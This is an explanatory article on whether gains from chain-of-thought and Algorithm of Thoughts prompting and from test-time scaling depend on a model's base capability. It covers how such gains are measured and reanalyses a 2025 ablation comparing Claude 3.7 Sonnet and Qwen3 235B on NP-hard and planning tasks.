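# Whether prompting and test-time scaling gains depend on base model capability

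## What base capability, prompting and test-time compute mean

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. How well it answers depends on its training and on how the user runs it. The user can write a prompt that shows the model how to look for an answer, let it write out long reasoning before answering, or run it several times and keep one of the results. These techniques often raise scores, but published results differ on which models benefit most.

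Suppose two models both fail a hard problem when simply asked for the answer. Both are then given a worked demonstration of a search and time to reason, and only one solves the problem. *Rethinking the Unsolvable* (Xia, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this result on a graph puzzle, where Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0 solved instances in 100 to 31 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B went from 0 to 2. Does the difference follow from how capable each model was beforehand? Does the same relation hold across model families, meaning sets of models such as Qwen or Llama that one developer builds by a similar recipe at different sizes?

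### The senses of "base model"

Researchers use "base model" in at least three ways. Those who train models usually mean a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through instruction tuning (training to follow requests) or reasoning training (training to work through problems at length before answering). Xia and colleagues instead use the label in their results tables for Claude and Qwen3 with the thinking mode switched off, although both models had already gone through reasoning training. The third usage is looser and covers any model that a technique is applied to. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), for instance, lists the "base LM" as one replaceable part of its method, alongside the search algorithm.

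Base capability is how well a model does without the technique under test. For a vote over ten answers, that is the model's score with a single answer, and for thinking mode, it is the score with thinking off. The gain is how much the score changes when the model uses the technique and everything else stays the same.

The simplest measure of base capability is a model's plain score on the task itself, but it applies only to that task. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five low-cost reasoning models on competition mathematics and programming. One of them, GLM-5, came second in mathematics and last in programming, so calling it "strong" or "weak" would make little sense without naming the task.

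The other measure is an independent index of many benchmarks. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduced models' scores on 29 outside benchmarks to five principal components, which are weighted combinations of the scores along which models differ. The first component rises with all 29 benchmarks. The second separates skill at carrying out tasks as an agent from knowledge and reasoning. Such an index is useful because models with similar starting scores can differ in how much they gain from more time. On a set of formal mathematics tasks that ran for up to twelve hours, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 started at similar scores and then diverged as the computation went on.

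### One trip, prompted three ways

Xia and colleagues print the prompts for a trip-planning task, which make the differences between prompting methods easy to see. In the worked example, a traveller wants to visit six European cities in sixteen days, taking only direct flights. The plan has to include a wedding in Milan on days 4 and 5, a visit to relatives in Copenhagen from day 5 to day 8, and a workshop in Vilnius from day 10 to day 14. A day spent travelling between two cities counts towards the stay in both. Each prompt gives the model a solution to this trip, followed by a new trip to plan, with ten cities in twenty-five days.

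| Prompt | What the model sees for the six-city trip |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The problem and the finished itinerary: Edinburgh, Milan, Copenhagen, Riga, Vilnius, Brussels, with dates |
| Chain of thought (CoT) | The itinerary built city by city. Edinburgh, days 1–4: keep. Milan, days 4–5, covers the wedding: keep. Copenhagen, days 5–8, covers the relatives: keep. Every step succeeds, through to Brussels |
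| Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT) | A search that starts badly. Riga, days 1–3. Milan next would cover days 3–4 and miss half the wedding: prune. The four other continuations fail too. Go back and start in Edinburgh. Copenhagen next: prune. Brussels: prune. Milan: keep. And so on, with more dead ends, to the same itinerary |

Direct prompting gives the model a problem, sometimes with example problems and their solutions, but doesn't demonstrate how to find a solution. The term describes only the prompt, so a reasoning model given a direct prompt may still write pages of working.

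A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. A prompt can elicit it with worked examples or with a bare instruction to reason step by step. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the version with examples in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested two other explanations for why it helped. To test whether the model only needed more tokens in which to compute, they had it print a row of dots, as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, before answering. To test whether the examples only helped it access relevant knowledge, they had it write the reasoning after the answer. Neither variant did much better than ordinary prompting on grade-school word problems. At least for the two large models tested, the steps had to have content and come before the answer to help much.

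The CoT example in the table shows no wrong choices. A model that imitates it learns a greedy search, picking a next city and moving on, and has no pattern to follow when that city turns out to be wrong. In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023) proposed examples that include failures. They worried that failed attempts added at random would only teach a model to keep retrying, so they based the examples on standard search algorithms, mostly depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up to the last open choice. The examples show how to list the options, extend one, judge whether it can still succeed, and return to an earlier point if it cannot. The model then runs its own search within one continuous piece of text.

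### Search inside the text and search outside it

In-context search covers any prompt whose worked examples show a search procedure that the model then carries out in its own output. Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT) is the fullest form. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting with a greedy example is a limiting case, in which the search never backtracks.

In external search, a program controls the procedure. In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game where the player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program prompts the model for possible first moves, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then prompts the model in separate calls to rate each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible. The program keeps the five best positions and repeats the cycle until there are no numbers left to combine. The model is never given the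 whole tree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this outside control program a harness, but the word now covers almost any software around a model that supplies tools, memory, context management or retries.

In external search, the program keeps track of which branches remain open, and the model only has to propose moves and judge them. In AoT, the model also has to do the bookkeeping, over a text that may run to thousands of tokens, and one slip in counting days can prune the only branch that leads to a valid trip. In-context search therefore probably requires a more capable model than external search, although external search needs many more calls.

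### Test-time scaling

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a model answers, without changing its weights. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as using more model evaluations than simply prompting for an answer requires. The usual classification comes from *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025).

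Parallel scaling draws several attempts at the same problem and turns them into one answer. It works only if at least one attempt is correct and a second step, called selection, picks it out. The share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct is called coverage, or pass@k. Selection can mean taking a majority vote over final answers, running candidate programs against tests, or having a model judge the attempts. Yang and colleagues point out that a vote uses no further model tokens, while a judge can use as many as another answer.

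In sequential scaling, each attempt builds on the previous one. Zhang and colleagues write this as $n_{t+1} = R(n_t, p)$, where a revision step $R$ produces the next state of the solution from the current state $n_t$ and the problem $p$. In the common version, the model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. The survey calls methods such as Tree of Thoughts hybrid because they branch and filter in rounds, which combines parallel and sequential scaling.

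In internal scaling, a developer trains a model, often by reinforcement learning, to write a long reasoning trace and determine when to stop. The training happens in advance, but the extra computation still happens when the model answers. Many current models have an adjustable thinking level. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, treats each model at each thinking level as a separate examinee.

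Researchers classify these methods differently. Zhang and colleagues count CoT as an early form of sequential scaling and AoT as hybrid scaling. Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Can Past Experience Accelerate LLM Reasoning?*, put tree search in its own class. Xia and colleagues treat prompting and scaling as separate choices, so an experimenter can combine any prompt with any kind of scaling. Their scheme is the clearest for studying gains, but the two choices are not fully independent. A prompt that demonstrates a search also makes the model write more, so adding AoT adds computation even if the experimenter didn't intend it.

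Internal scaling has also changed the baseline. In the 2022 chain-of-thought experiments, the baseline was an answer with no working. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, it is one attempt with a reasoning allowance of up to 131,072 tokens on a mathematics problem. Both papers call their baseline "direct", but gains over the two baselines are different quantities. Yang and colleagues treat a score as a fact about a whole configuration, which includes the model, the task, the information available to the model, the harness and the budget. That seems the safer way to read all such numbers.

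### How the gain could depend on capability

Gains may rise with capability, because a model must be able to carry out a technique before the technique can help it. Wei and colleagues reported the first well-known case, in which chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often scored worse than with ordinary prompting. The trip example suggests why, since a model that cannot tell which branches have failed cannot use a demonstration of backtracking.

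Gains could just as plausibly fall as models improve. Strong models may already do what the technique is meant to elicit, since reasoning training teaches many of them to check their work and change course unprompted, or they may have few problems left to get right.

The relation between base capability and the gain from test-time compute can differ between tasks, even within one study. Yang and colleagues let each of five models write two programs and keep the one that passed more of the public examples. GLM-5, the weakest at programming, rose from 66% to 81%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest, stayed at 99%, where it had almost no room to improve. When each model wrote three solutions to a mathematics problem and chose among them, Flash was again the strongest at the outset, but it had room to improve and gained ten points, against five or fewer for the others. There were only sixty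 mathematics problems, with one run on each, so ten points is six problems.

The remaining candidate is a peak in the middle, where models of medium skill gain the most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this pattern for test-time compute in general: a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures, a model of medium skill has some correct paths within reach, and a highly skilled one has already solved most of the problems. Arithmetic gives the same shape. Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts at each problem and has a perfect way to spot a correct one. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries gains about one percentage point, one that succeeds once in five gains 69, and one that succeeds 95% of the time can gain only 5. Actual gains are smaller because real attempts tend to share mistakes and real selection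 is imperfect.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar peak in the gains from reasoning when it varied problem difficulty instead of the model. It compared pairs of models, one with trained reasoning and one without, on puzzles of increasing complexity. The non-thinking model did as well or better on easy puzzles, the thinking model did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on the hardest.

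If gains rise and then fall as base capability increases, each of the other two patterns is part of that curve. Gains will rise with capability in an experiment that covers only models too weak for its tasks, and fall in one that covers only models already near the maximum score. The amount of help may also matter. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made better use of a moderate number of solved examples than one with 8 billion, but with very long prompts the smaller model caught up and the larger one got worse.

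Which pattern holds matters to evaluators. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the reported score and the score that better elicitation would have produced. If the gap were the same for every model, a test with direct prompting would at least rank models correctly. If the gap grows with capability, the same test understates the strongest models most, and a score of zero is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

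## How gains are measured, and how the measure changes the answer

Whether a gain rises or falls with capability depends partly on how the gain is measured. Suppose a technique lifts a weak model from 10% to 20% on some benchmark and a strong one from 60% to 75%. The strong model gained more percentage points, but the weak one doubled its score. Researchers use four measures, and which model benefited more can depend on the measure. In the table, $s$ is the score without the technique and $s'$ is the score with it.

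| Measure | Definition | Weak model, 10% to 20% | Strong model, 60% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | $s' - s$ | 10 | 15 |
| Ratio | $s'/s$ | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Log odds | $\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} - \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Compute multiplier | $C'/C$, where $C$ is the computation that went into training the model and $C'$ is what a model of the same kind would need to reach $s'$ without the technique | Depends on how scores grow with training | Depends on how scores grow with training |

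Percentage points matter most to a user because they measure how many more problems are solved. Log odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, so a gain of one unit raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%.

Some evidence favours log odds as the natural scale for model scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results on 19 reasoning tasks and found that statistical models of capability fitted better after scores were converted to log odds. Plotted against model size, the scores roughly follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which becomes a straight line in log odds. The fit is loose, however, with the curve explaining between 12% and 52% of the variation among models, depending on the task.

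### One mechanism, three patterns

The earlier example of ten independent attempts with perfect selection also shows how much the choice of measure matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all ten fail with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, so the chance of success is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. For a model with $p = 0.01$, that is about $1 - 0.904 = 0.096$.

| Success with one attempt | Success with ten | Gain in points | Ratio | Gain in log odds |
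|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.23 | 0.927 | 69.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.9999999999 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 20.8 |

The technique is identical in every row. Yet the ratio falls as the model improves, the point gain peaks in the middle, and the log-odds gain rises. This is no accident of the three values. With $q = 1-p$ and $k$ attempts, the two relative measures simplify to

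$$\text{ratio} = 1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{k-1}, \qquad \text{log-odds gain} = \ln\left(1 + q^{-1} + q^{-2} + \dots + q^{-(k-1)}\right).$$

A better model has a smaller $q$, which shrinks every term of the ratio after the first and enlarges every matching term inside the logarithm. The two measures therefore move in opposite directions for any number of attempts. The point gain is largest at $p = 1 - k^{-1/(k-1)}$, which is 0.5 for two attempts, 0.226 for ten and 0.045 for a hundred. Which "medium skill" model gains the most points therefore also depends on the number of attempts.

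One mechanism can produce all three candidate patterns (rising, falling and peaked), and two papers can reach different conclusions about which models benefit even when their results are consistent. A benchmark average can't simply be used as $p$ in the formula, because $p$ is the success rate on a single problem. A model that averages 23% might solve 23% of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case ten attempts per problem would not raise its score.

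### The compute multiplier

Converting gains into training computation gives a common unit to techniques tested on different benchmarks. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute $C$.
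2. Measure the score of an equally trained model with the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ at which a model without the technique would reach that higher score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

They relied on published results and ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound. On grade-school mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than scaling it up to 540 billion parameters did, which implies a multiplier of about 9. Most of the techniques they surveyed had multipliers above 5.

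A multiplier depends as much on the training curve as on the technique. If extra training barely raises a score, even a modest gain from the technique translates into an enormous multiplier. Davidson and colleagues obtained a multiplier of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on competition mathematics, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They considered some of the estimates made this way implausibly high. For agent tasks that no model can attempt without tools, the multiplier is undefined because no amount of training compute could serve as $C'$.

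Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, ran a controlled version. They trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, on the same collection of datasets. Each model then answered MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, with and without passages retrieved from those same datasets. To find $C'$, they fitted a curve to the five scores without retrieval:

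$$y = 0.25 + \frac{0.6907}{1+\exp\left(-0.7968\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10}(2.48\times 10^{22})\right)\right)}$$

The curve starts at 25%, the score from guessing among four options, and levels off at 94.07%, because some of the exam's questions are faulty. The smallest model took $5.64\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train and scored 60.63% with retrieval. The curve reaches that score at $2.98\times10^{22}$ operations, so the multiplier is 5.28. One can also calculate the other three measures from the published scores.

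| Parameters | MMLU without and with retrieval | Points | Ratio | Log odds | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.73% → 60.63% | 11.9 | 1.24 | 0.48 | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.21% → 69.43% | 9.2 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.23% → 74.10% | 7.9 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.07% → 77.75% | 6.7 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.33% → 81.86% | 5.5 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 2.88 |

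Here the measures mostly agree that larger models gained less from retrieval. The exception is the rise in the multiplier from 5.28 to 7.17, which Fang and colleagues took as a sign that retrieval benefits from better base models. One step seems too little evidence for that conclusion. The smallest model scored about two points below the fitted curve, and the next one about two points above it. Reading $C$ off the curve at each model's actual score, instead of using its true training compute, gives multipliers of 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0, which removes the rise. The figure for the largest model is also an extrapolation, since its $C'$ is nearly three times the compute of any model the team trained.

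On a curve of this shape, once the scores are rescaled to run from the floor to the ceiling, a log-odds gain of $\Delta$ corresponds to a multiplier of $10^{\Delta/0.7968}$. The slope, 0.7968 here, differs between benchmarks and between model families, so two families with equal log-odds gains can have very different multipliers. Fang and colleagues used their own curve to rate a majority vote by Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which raised its MMLU score from 71.6% to 75.3%. This gave a multiplier of 2.1, on the assumption that Llama's scores grow with training as the curve describes.

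### Floors and ceilings

A floor or ceiling on scores can hide a trend or create one. On the graph puzzle described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B both solved 0 of 100 instances before they received a worked search. A model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero on such a test 13% of the time, so the two zeros do not show that the models had the same true success rate. The ratio and log-odds gain are also undefined when the baseline is zero.

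A more sensitive measurement can sometimes separate models that all score at the floor. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) did this for MMLU and grade-school mathematics by giving models extra training on each task. These models had shown no ability when given a few solved examples, and the aim was to predict when the ability would appear.

Log odds are hard to measure when accuracy is close to 100%. The model in the last row of the repeated-attempts table fails once in ten billion problems. It would almost certainly get every problem right on a test of 1,000, making its measured log-odds gain infinite. A common correction is to add half a success and half a failure to each count. With this correction, the measured gain is 5.4 on a test of 1,000 problems and 3.1 on a test of 100, while the true gain is 20.8. The measured gain then depends mostly on the number of problems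 in the test, so a claim that gains keep rising among models with near-perfect accuracy deserves little weight if it rests on log odds alone.

### Noise in the baseline

Plotting each model's gain against its baseline score on the same task tends to produce a downward slope, even when capability has no effect on the gain. The gain is the score with the technique minus the baseline score, so luck in the baseline run affects both axes. A lucky run makes a model look more capable and its gain look smaller.

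To see how large the effect can be, suppose that every model truly gains the same amount. Let $T$ be a model's true baseline, and let each measured score contain independent random error $e$ of the same size. The fitted slope of gain against baseline will then be about

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If a model solves each of sixty problems half the time, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. If the models' true baselines have the same spread and all the models gain equally, the slope of measured gain against measured baseline is −0.5. A model that scores ten points higher at baseline will then appear, on average, to gain five points less.

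A simple fix is to run the baseline twice, using one run for the horizontal axis and the other to calculate the gain, so that the same measurement error doesn't affect both axes. Averaging more runs also helps, as does using an independent measure of capability.

### Measuring capability apart from the task

Even without noise, a model's score on the task is a poor measure of its capability. A model family trained on the task will start with a higher score and have less to gain from a prompt, which looks the same as gains shrinking as capability rises. An index built only from other benchmarks avoids this problem.

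Such an index needs construct validity, meaning that it must measure what its users claim it measures. The usual tool is factor analysis, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation peculiar to each one (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). Several recent analyses found that a single factor explains most of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributed 75% of the variance to one factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70% in another dataset. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found a correlation of just 0.04 between a test of writing code and a test of hard general knowledge.

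It is less clear what the dominant dimension is. Kearns found that it partly reflects model size. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the 19 tasks, and controlling for the number of parameters cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers of the leading models rarely publish their sizes, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead, with data from a public leaderboard captured in July 2026. A logistic curve in release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend from every benchmark lowered that factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range included no drop.

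A graph of gain against a capability index may largely show how gain varies with release date. Newer models tend to have had more reasoning training and to accept longer prompts, and both could change how they respond to a technique. Comparing models released within a few months of each other removes much of this problem.

A single index also misses some of the variation in benchmark scores. Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well. Kearns also built a model with several capabilities, which predicted unseen tasks better than one based on principal components, but chance could explain the difference.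 One index is probably good enough to rank models by general capability, but two models with the same index value could still differ in planning or in following a long procedure. A study of search prompts should therefore check whether its result holds when it includes a second capability dimension.

### What a cross-family test needs

Models from different families differ in training data as well as capability. One developer may have trained on thousands of worked puzzle searches and another on none, so the same prompt would show a routine that is familiar to one model and new to the other. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes practice on related tasks from contamination with the test questions themselves. Practice can build real ability, but a score on leaked questions partly measures memory.

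Training on examples of a task or on leaked test questions can shift a baseline. Alpaca and Vicuna are both fine-tuned from LLaMA. *Task Contamination* (2023) found 33 examples of one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, in Vicuna's fine-tuning data and none in Alpaca's. On that task, Vicuna improved on LLaMA by 10.6%, and Alpaca improved on it by 3.1%. Leaked questions are also common. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500, a set of competition problems, in widely used open training datasets. When they removed retrieved documents that overlapped with the test, most of the MMLU gain from retrieval remained, but the Math-500 results showed more sign of contamination.

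Researchers can check open training data directly for overlap with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-copies and paraphrases. Outsiders cannot check a closed model's training data this way, so testing it on new problems is safer.

Context length and how well a model follows the required format also affect measured gains, especially for search prompts. An Algorithm of Thoughts prompt is long and the model's own search is usually longer, so a model can run out of context halfway and score zero however well it searches. The output is usually graded by a program, which may also give zero to a correct itinerary in the wrong layout. Worked examples show the layout as well as the method, so a model family that follows instructions loosely could gain just from seeing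 the layout, unless the direct prompt also includes a solved example.

These differences make it risky to put all the models on one graph. Suppose three models in an older family have index values of 20, 30 and 40 and gain 8, 6 and 4 points. Three models in a newer family have values of 50, 60 and 70 and gain 16, 14 and 12 points. Within each family, the gain falls by two points for every ten points of capability. But a single line fitted to all six models slopes upwards, because the newer family is both more capable and, for some other reason, more responsive. Comparing one Claude model with one Qwen model gives even weaker evidence, because the two differ in both capability and family.

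A sound test therefore needs several sizes from each of several families. Davidson and colleagues recommended controlled experiments within one family, on benchmarks chosen in advance. A cross-family test would repeat that experiment in each family and compare the results. For model $i$ in family $f$, one can write

$$g_{if} = a_f + b_f\,\theta_{if} + \text{error},$$

where $g$ is the gain and $\theta$ the independent capability index. The term $a_f$ covers how responsive the family is in general, and $b_f$ is how its gain changes with capability. If $b_f$ has the same sign and a similar size in every family, the pattern holds across them even when $a_f$ differs. Testing for a peak requires a curved term as well, and at least four sizes per family to estimate it with any confidence.

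The problems should be new and span several difficulty levels, so that each model has a level at which its baseline score is well above zero and well below the maximum. Researchers can then compare the models both on identical problems and on problems chosen to give them equal baseline scores. These comparisons may give different answers. A stronger model might gain more on a fixed set of hard puzzles only because the weaker one scores near zero, and gain no more than the weaker one when both start from 30%.

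Every model should get the same prompt and enough space to finish, and experimenters should count truncated and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Each model should run at the same thinking level in the experiment as in the capability index. Above all, a study should report each model's scores with and without the technique, because readers can calculate three of the four measures from them. The fourth, the compute multiplier, also requires a training curve for each model family, and outsiders seldom have the data to draw one for a closed model.

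## The 2025 ablation on NP-hard and planning problems

The experiment by Xia and colleagues that supplied the trip prompts above covered only two models, far fewer than a sound cross-family test needs. But it varied the prompt and the test-time scaling separately on four hard tasks, so its results show how the two combine. Researchers call a study that adds or removes components to find out which ones matter an ablation. Xia and colleagues concluded that the effectiveness of all these techniques is "highly correlated" with the base model's inherent capability.

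### Four tasks and twelve configurations

Xia and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had underestimated language models by using overly simple prompts. They tabulated 17 earlier studies of reasoning, all of which used direct prompting. Five also used chain-of-thought (CoT) examples, and only one used Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT) examples. None combined AoT with a thinking mode.

Two of the tasks are NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method for either would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. In Vertex Cover, the graph puzzle mentioned earlier, the solver gets a network of points joined by lines and must choose a limited number of points so that every line touches at least one of them. In 3-Dimensional Matching, the solver gets a list of triples, each with one item from each of three sets, and must choose triples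 that use every item exactly once. The instances follow the method of *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (2025), a benchmark with adjustable difficulty on which every tested model scored below 10% at the extreme settings.

The other two tasks, Trip Planning and Meeting Planning, are written in ordinary language. Trip Planning is the task from the earlier example, and Meeting Planning involves scheduling meetings with friends around their free hours and the travel time between places. Each task had 100 instances at difficulty level 10, the hardest. Answers had to satisfy every constraint on the NP-hard tasks and exactly match the reference or optimal solution on the planning tasks.

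The ablation used Qwen3 235B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users can switch their thinking mode on and off. It tested each model with three prompts (direct, CoT and AoT), each in four settings: no scaling, best of three attempts, self-refinement (the model revises its first answer) and thinking on. Each table cell gives the number of instances solved out of 100 with the direct, CoT and AoT prompts, in that order.

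| Task | Model | No scaling | Best of three | Self-refinement | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover | Qwen3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Vertex Cover | Claude | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 5 / 3 | 2 / 21 / 31 |
| 3-Dimensional Matching | Qwen3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| 3-Dimensional Matching | Claude | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 / 15 |
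| Trip Planning | Qwen3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 24 / 30 |
| Trip Planning | Claude | 0 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 8 / 9 | 0 / 9 / 7 | 4 / 26 / 40 |
| Meeting Planning | Qwen3 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 8 |
| Meeting Planning | Claude | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 8 / 20 |

Large gains appeared only when a model had both a worked example and its thinking mode. Without thinking, no configuration solved more than 9 instances, and with thinking and a direct prompt, the best result was 4. On Trip Planning, Claude solved 3 instances with AoT alone, 4 with thinking alone and 40 with both.

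Claude's 40-point gain on Trip Planning with both the prompt and thinking mode is far more than the sum of the two separate gains. The surplus is smaller in log odds. With the usual correction of adding half a success and half a failure, summing the separate effects in log odds predicts a score of 25%. The same calculation predicts 7% on Vertex Cover, where Claude scored 31%. The prompt and thinking mode therefore probably reinforce each other, but the baselines of zero make it hard to tell by how much.

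### A correlation across two models

Xia and colleagues based the claim of a high correlation on the Trip Planning results with one technique at a time. Qwen3 stayed at 0 out of 100, while Claude reached 2 with CoT, 3 with AoT and 4 with thinking. These counts are very small. If both models had the same true success rate, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.25 for 3 against 0 and 0.12 for 4 against 0 (Fisher's exact test).

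Pooling the four tasks makes the comparison a little more informative. With thinking alone, Claude solved 8 of 400 instances and Qwen3 solved none (p ≈ 0.008). With the AoT prompt alone, Claude solved 4 and Qwen3 solved none (p = 0.12). So there is fair evidence that Claude gained more from thinking, but not that it gained more from the AoT prompt alone.

Even with larger counts, two models cannot establish a correlation. Any two points lie on a straight line, so a correlation across two models is always +1 or −1, or undefined if the two tie. Xia and colleagues also give no independent measure of capability. Their only scores without any of the techniques are for direct prompting with thinking off, where both models solved 0 of 400. The idea that Claude has more inherent capability therefore comes from the same results it is supposed to explain.

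*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet among its three strongest models, along with the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, but that ranking uses the same kind of problem, so it isn't independent either. Claude and Qwen3 also belong to different families, which could explain part of the gap.

The results with thinking on are much more informative because the counts are larger. The next table shows each model's gain when AoT replaced the direct prompt. The intervals assume all runs are independent and are rough where a count is near zero.

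| Task | Claude's gain | Qwen3's gain | Claude's gain minus Qwen3's (95% interval) | p for the two AoT scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover | 2 → 31 | 0 → 2 | 27 points (17 to 37) | below 0.000001 |
| 3-Dimensional Matching | 1 → 15 | 0 → 1 | 13 points (5 to 21) | 0.0003 |
| Meeting Planning | 1 → 20 | 0 → 8 | 11 points (1 to 21) | 0.024 |
| Trip Planning | 4 → 40 | 0 → 30 | 6 points (−8 to 20) | 0.18 |

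Claude gained more than Qwen3 on every task, but the margin varied widely. On Vertex Cover, the margin was large, and those results alone would suggest that Qwen3 could barely use a search prompt. On Trip Planning, Qwen3 seemed to use one almost as well as Claude, and the results are compatible with no difference between them. A single general capability score for each model could not have predicted both results.

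Xia and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 struggles with complex numerical and abstract reasoning and does better when a problem is in ordinary language. This is plausible but untested, and rewriting the Vertex Cover instances as stories without changing the networks would test it. Qwen3 might also have reached its output limit on the longer searches, but the published counts do not separate wrong answers from truncated ones.

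Xia and colleagues report an improvement of up to 30 times. With a direct prompt, Qwen3 scored 0 on Trip Planning under every kind of scaling, so no ratio can be calculated from that baseline. The 30-fold figure fits the rise from 1% (AoT with self-refinement) to 30% (AoT with thinking), but both use the same prompt. The 1% score is also only one success in 100, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 1,000. For Claude with thinking on, replacing the direct prompt with AoT multiplied the score by 10 on Trip Planning and by 20 on Meeting Planning, and the gains on the other two tasks fell in between.

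### What the worked examples supplied

Part of the gain from direct prompting to CoT or AoT may come from clearer rules rather than from the demonstration of search. The direct prompt contained five trips with their finished itineraries, and a model had to infer from them that the last day in one city is also the first day in the next. The CoT and AoT prompts contained only one trip, but they stated this overlap rule, listed which dates were fixed, and explained how the days must add up. A direct prompt with the same rules and no worked search would have separated the two effects.

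Comparing CoT with AoT avoids this problem, at least for Trip Planning, where both printed prompts contain the same rules and the same six-city trip, and only the AoT prompt includes the dead ends. With thinking on, Claude solved 57 of 400 instances across the four tasks with CoT and 106 with AoT, while Qwen3 solved 27 and 41. The example with backtracking thus added about 12 percentage points for Claude and 3.5 for Qwen3, and the 95% interval for the difference between those gains is about 2 to 15 points. This is probably the experiment's best support for the view that the more capable model benefits more from a demonstrated search, assuming Claude was the more capable model.

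Most of Qwen3's gain on Trip Planning came without backtracking. It went from 0 to 24 with the greedy CoT example and to 30 with the AoT example, which included dead ends. On 3-Dimensional Matching, by contrast, Claude solved 2 instances with CoT and 15 with AoT.

Someone also had to write the algorithm into the prompt, so the model only had to apply it to a larger trip. This is a narrower ability than devising a search without help, and Xia and colleagues list the reliance on hand-written examples as a limitation of their work.

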